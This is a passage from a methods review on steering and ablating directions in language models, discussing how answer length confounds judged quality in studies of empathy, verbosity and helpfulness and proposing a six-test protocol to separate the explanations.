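Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed the best-known adjustment of this kind, which is also the source of the length-corrected win rates in Hu and colleagues' experiments. They model the probability that a judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed baseline's as

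$$\sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right),$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length, $s$ is its standard deviation and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. They fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model, then set the length term to zero. The result is an estimate of the win rate if both models' answers had the same length.

The adjustment works fairly well for comparing models. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment, but only from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

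Adjusted win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length, however. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the requested length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check for positivity, so its adjusted rates may be inaccurate when a model's answers rarely match the baseline's in length.

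Dubois and colleagues also showed that the adjustment can fail badly. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The unadjusted win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted rate without any safeguard was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and estimated the model's quality from the intact good answers. Penalising large values of $\phi$ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted rate. The same error could inflate the adjusted win rate of an intervention that makes a model end its worse answers early.

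### An ablation that shortened answers by a third

Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, faced this problem when ablating two directions for empathy. Recognition concerns whether a reply shows understanding of the person's experience, and Resonance concerns whether it responds with warmth. Each direction is the difference in mean activation between 100 exchanges with high labels and 100 with low ones, taken from EPITOME, a collection of online support conversations labeled for how much empathy each reply expresses.

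Jisun removed one direction at a time from every layer and at every token while a model answered the prompts. For comparison, Jisun ran the same prompts with each of five random directions removed. Removing Recognition in Gemma-2-9B had the clearest effect. Across 50 prompts, the answers averaged 65.9 words, compared with 100.2 under the random ablations.

GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 7 for understanding and for warmth. A classifier trained on EPITOME also scored them from 0 to 2 for understanding. The table shows how much the ablation changed each score relative to the random ablations.

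| Jisun | GPT-4o, understanding | GPT-4o, warmth | Classifier, understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | −0.404 | −0.240 | −0.199 |
| Adjusted for length | −0.173 | −0.073 | −0.292 |
| Adjusted for length and prompt | −0.133 | −0.003 | −0.193 |

GPT-4o's ratings rose by about 0.0067 points per additional word. The ablation shortened responses by about 34 words, which at that rate accounts for 0.23 of the 0.40 points lost on understanding. Neither of the effects on GPT-4o's ratings was statistically significant after adjustment for both length and prompt.

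The classifier's scores fell slightly, but not significantly, as answers grew longer, so adjusting for length alone made the estimated loss larger. With both adjustments, the estimated loss (95% interval 0.03 to 0.35) was almost the same as with neither.

Jisun concludes that the ablation lowered GPT-4o's rating largely by shortening the answers, but that reduced length alone doesn't explain the fall in the classifier's score. Jisun doesn't claim that the direction selectively encodes understanding, because the ablation may have changed other things, such as how specific the answers were.

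That caution is right, and it applies to GPT-4o's result too. An effect mediated by length isn't necessarily a judging error. A 100-word reply may include a sentence naming what the person is going through that a 66-word reply leaves out. GPT-4o would then be right to rate the shorter reply lower, and adjusting for length would hide a real loss of empathy.

The classifier's result also has weaknesses. Jisun attributes its insensitivity to length partly to its reading only the first 64 tokens. The average answer probably filled that window in both conditions, but shorter answers may also begin differently. On 617 test items, the classifier never predicted the middle level of understanding, so it can detect only coarse differences. A second check, which averaged the random ablations for each prompt, found a similar loss of 0.22, but this was only marginally significant ($p = 0.06$). Because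 the ablation almost always shortened the answer, this check had to extrapolate to answers of equal length.

Six volunteers read pairs of replies that Jisun had written to differ in warmth, and they picked the warmer reply in only 23 of 42 choices. Their judgements of the steered answers were therefore uninformative.

The finding is also limited to one direction in one model. Ablation had no clear effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but Jisun tested those models with only 15 prompts, too few to detect changes smaller than about a point. Even in Gemma, the unadjusted loss shrank from 0.53 points with 15 prompts to 0.40 with 50.

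Steering with the Resonance direction raised the classifier's warmth score by 0.29 in Qwen, about 26% of the gap between Qwen's answers to emotional and neutral prompts. The gains were 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. Jisun limited these answers to 90 tokens, so added length could have had little effect on the result.

### Steering length and losing the longest answers

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) deliberately steered length to test whether storing a model's weights at lower precision changes how it responds to steering. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference of means between verbose and terse examples matched by prompt, then added it at the last token position during step-by-step reasoning.

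Matching by prompt prevents the vector from encoding differences between the questions. It doesn't separate token count from verbosity, or either of them from explanation.

Bhandari and Wade counted an answer as a failure if it reached 2,048 tokens without ending or became too repetitive. They excluded failures when measuring length, but reported the failure rate as an equally important outcome. The excluded answers are "not missing at random", because steering towards verbosity can cause more failures, especially among the longest answers.

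For example, suppose five answers have 400, 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,200 tokens, and steering doubles them all. The longest would now need 2,400 tokens, so it hits the limit and is dropped. The remaining four have a median of 1,400, so steering appears to have raised the median by 75% when it actually doubled it. If the hardest questions get the longest answers, dropping those answers also makes the steered model look more accurate. Bhandari and Wade therefore counted unfinished answers as wrong when measuring accuracy.

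In all four models, stronger steering towards verbosity gradually lengthened answers until they ran on to the limit or collapsed. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the median length rose from 203 to 258 tokens before answers began to fail. Steering towards brevity shortened answers by only 12% to 30% before the models began to produce empty output. The reduction of about 30% in Llama-3.1-8B is close to the 32% that Merzouk and colleagues achieved with a different length direction. Lower precision didn't change this general pattern.

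Unlike Merzouk and colleagues, Bhandari and Wade measured accuracy on school maths problems while steering length. After they excluded steering strengths at which more than 10% of generations failed, moderate lengthening lowered the full-precision models' accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points. This is some evidence that answers can get longer without much harm to correctness. However, the Llama results were unstable, and the Qwen and Gemma estimates are interpolated from accuracy measured at other strengths. Bhandari and Wade had no accuracy figures for shortened answers, which could obviously lose a necessary step.

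Their first accuracy test also shows that a flat score is evidence against damage only if the test is sensitive to the intervention. They had planned to use MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the model answers in a single pass, so steering only the last token position intervened just once. Accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength, but it fell from 80% to 36% when they steered every position.

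### Measuring only the first tokens

Comparing the same number of tokens from every answer avoids some of these problems. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* used only the first 50 tokens of each answer for several measures of steering towards honesty and compassion, to compare answers of different lengths fairly. These measures included how far the activations moved along the direction and how likely the text was under the unsteered model.

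Adding the compassion vector uniformly at high strengths increased the length of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so it probably cut many of those answers short. Two other methods, which steered only tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of a boundary, produced answers no longer than the model's ordinary compassionate ones.

The 50-token limit applied to the measures of activations and likelihood. The compassion scores came from a language model that judged the responses separately, so length could still affect them. The researchers ran their main uniform steering experiments at a strength below the range where length jumped, which reduces this problem.

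Early tokens are also an incomplete sample of an answer. A verbose answer may restate the question for its first 50 tokens, and a good caveat may come at the end. So an early-token score can show that steering changed how an answer begins, but not whether the whole answer became more helpful.

### A protocol for separating the explanations

The six tests below combine methods from different studies, with some additions, and none of those studies ran all six. They are meant for a candidate helpfulness direction in a generating model, but most of the existing experiments tested other traits.

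The first test is to repeat the intervention with random directions of the same norm as the candidate vector. Jisun's experiments show why the norm must match. Random vectors scaled to the spread of the activations barely changed the text, but random vectors with the same norm as the Recognition vector changed it about as much as Recognition did. The rewriting was therefore an effect of the vector's norm. By contrast, the rise in Qwen's warmth score was larger than the effect of any of the 12 random directions of equal norm.

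In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering a model's stories towards social events raised the share of such events by 17.1 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24.4 points, both at the lower of two strengths. A random direction also lowered the share, so part of the fall might have been unrelated to social events. The intended direction still passed the comparison with the random one, whether steering towards or away from social events, and counts of social events per token changed in the same way as the shares.

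Second, researchers should test several positive and negative strengths and report failures at each one. Merzouk and colleagues, Jisun, and Bhandari and Wade all varied the strength. In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026), the length of a model's reasoning changed roughly linearly with steering strength within a limited range, but larger strengths severely degraded its language. Testing only one strength can't show whether a result comes from the stable range or from a model that is starting to break down.

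Fixed-length decoding blocks the end marker until an answer reaches a chosen length and then cuts the text, so steered and unsteered answers have the same number of tokens. This estimates a controlled direct effect, although the forced text may be unnatural. Running it at both the usual unsteered length and the longer steered length is more informative. At the unsteered length, a direction that adds useful points may show no benefit because the steered model has not reached them yet. At the steered length, the unsteered model has to fill the extra space, and the benefit should appear. The 50-token measures and Jisun's 64-token classifier are partial versions of this test, since both compare only the beginnings of answers.

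The fourth test scores complete answers with a measure that does not reward length. For helpfulness, this could be a list of points the reader needs, written before anyone sees the answers, with no credit for repeating a point. Researchers should check the measure by padding some answers and confirming that their scores stay the same. Jisun's classifier came close to such a measure for empathy, as did the accuracy scores in *Steering Under Compression* for maths, except on answers that hit the token limit.

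Neutral padding can also estimate the mediated effect. The researcher pads unsteered answers to the length of the steered ones and has the judge score them with and without padding. If padding raises the score as much as steering does, length alone could explain the improvement. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4, acting as a judge, tended to reject answers repeated three times, but in another example it preferred a deliberately redundant answer to a simple question. Researchers need several kinds of padding because a judge may penalise one and reward another.

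Finally, a crossed test steers along a length direction and a quality direction separately, and measures both length and quality each time. Jisun did this for the two kinds of empathy. In Qwen, adding Resonance raised the warmth score by 0.29 and lowered the understanding score by 0.12, while adding Recognition did not raise the warmth score, so the effect on warmth was not a general rise in empathy scores. For length and helpfulness, quality should be measured as in the fourth test, or the judge's bias toward longer answers will make the two directions look more alike than they are.

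The table shows what these tests should find if a direction encodes only one thing. Token count means when the answer stops. Verbosity means how many words the model uses for each point, and content means how many needed points it includes. Judged quality means features that a judge rewards at any length, such as correctness or a reassuring tone. The predictions assume positive steering and a judge that gives some credit for length and padding.

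| Test | Token count | Verbosity | Content | Judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes more than under random directions | Length | Words per point | Number of needed points | Judge's score |
| Increasing strength, before failures begin | Length rises, points rise little | Length rises, points do not | Points and length rise, then points level off | Score rises, length need not |
| Judge's score at the unsteered length | No change | Falls | Little change | Rises |
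| Judge's score at the steered length | No change | Little change or falls | Rises | Rises |
| Length-insensitive score, complete answers | Little change | No change | Rises | Rises if the scorer covers the feature |
| Padding unsteered answers to the steered length | Reproduces the judge's gain | Reproduces the judge's gain | Reproduces part of the gain | Reproduces little of the gain |
| Crossed test against a length direction | Same effects | Similar effects, with more words per point | More needed points per added word | Score rises more for the same added length |

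No single test reliably distinguishes all four explanations. For example, padding doesn't separate token count from verbosity, but the comparison at the unsteered length does, because a verbose answer covers less at the same length. More than one explanation may also apply to the same direction. If padding reproduces half of the judge's gain and coverage of the needed points accounts for the rest, the direction probably encodes both length and content.

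None of these studies ran the most important tests for helpfulness. They did not pad unsteered answers to match the length of steered ones, force both to the longer steered length, or cross a length direction with a helpfulness direction.
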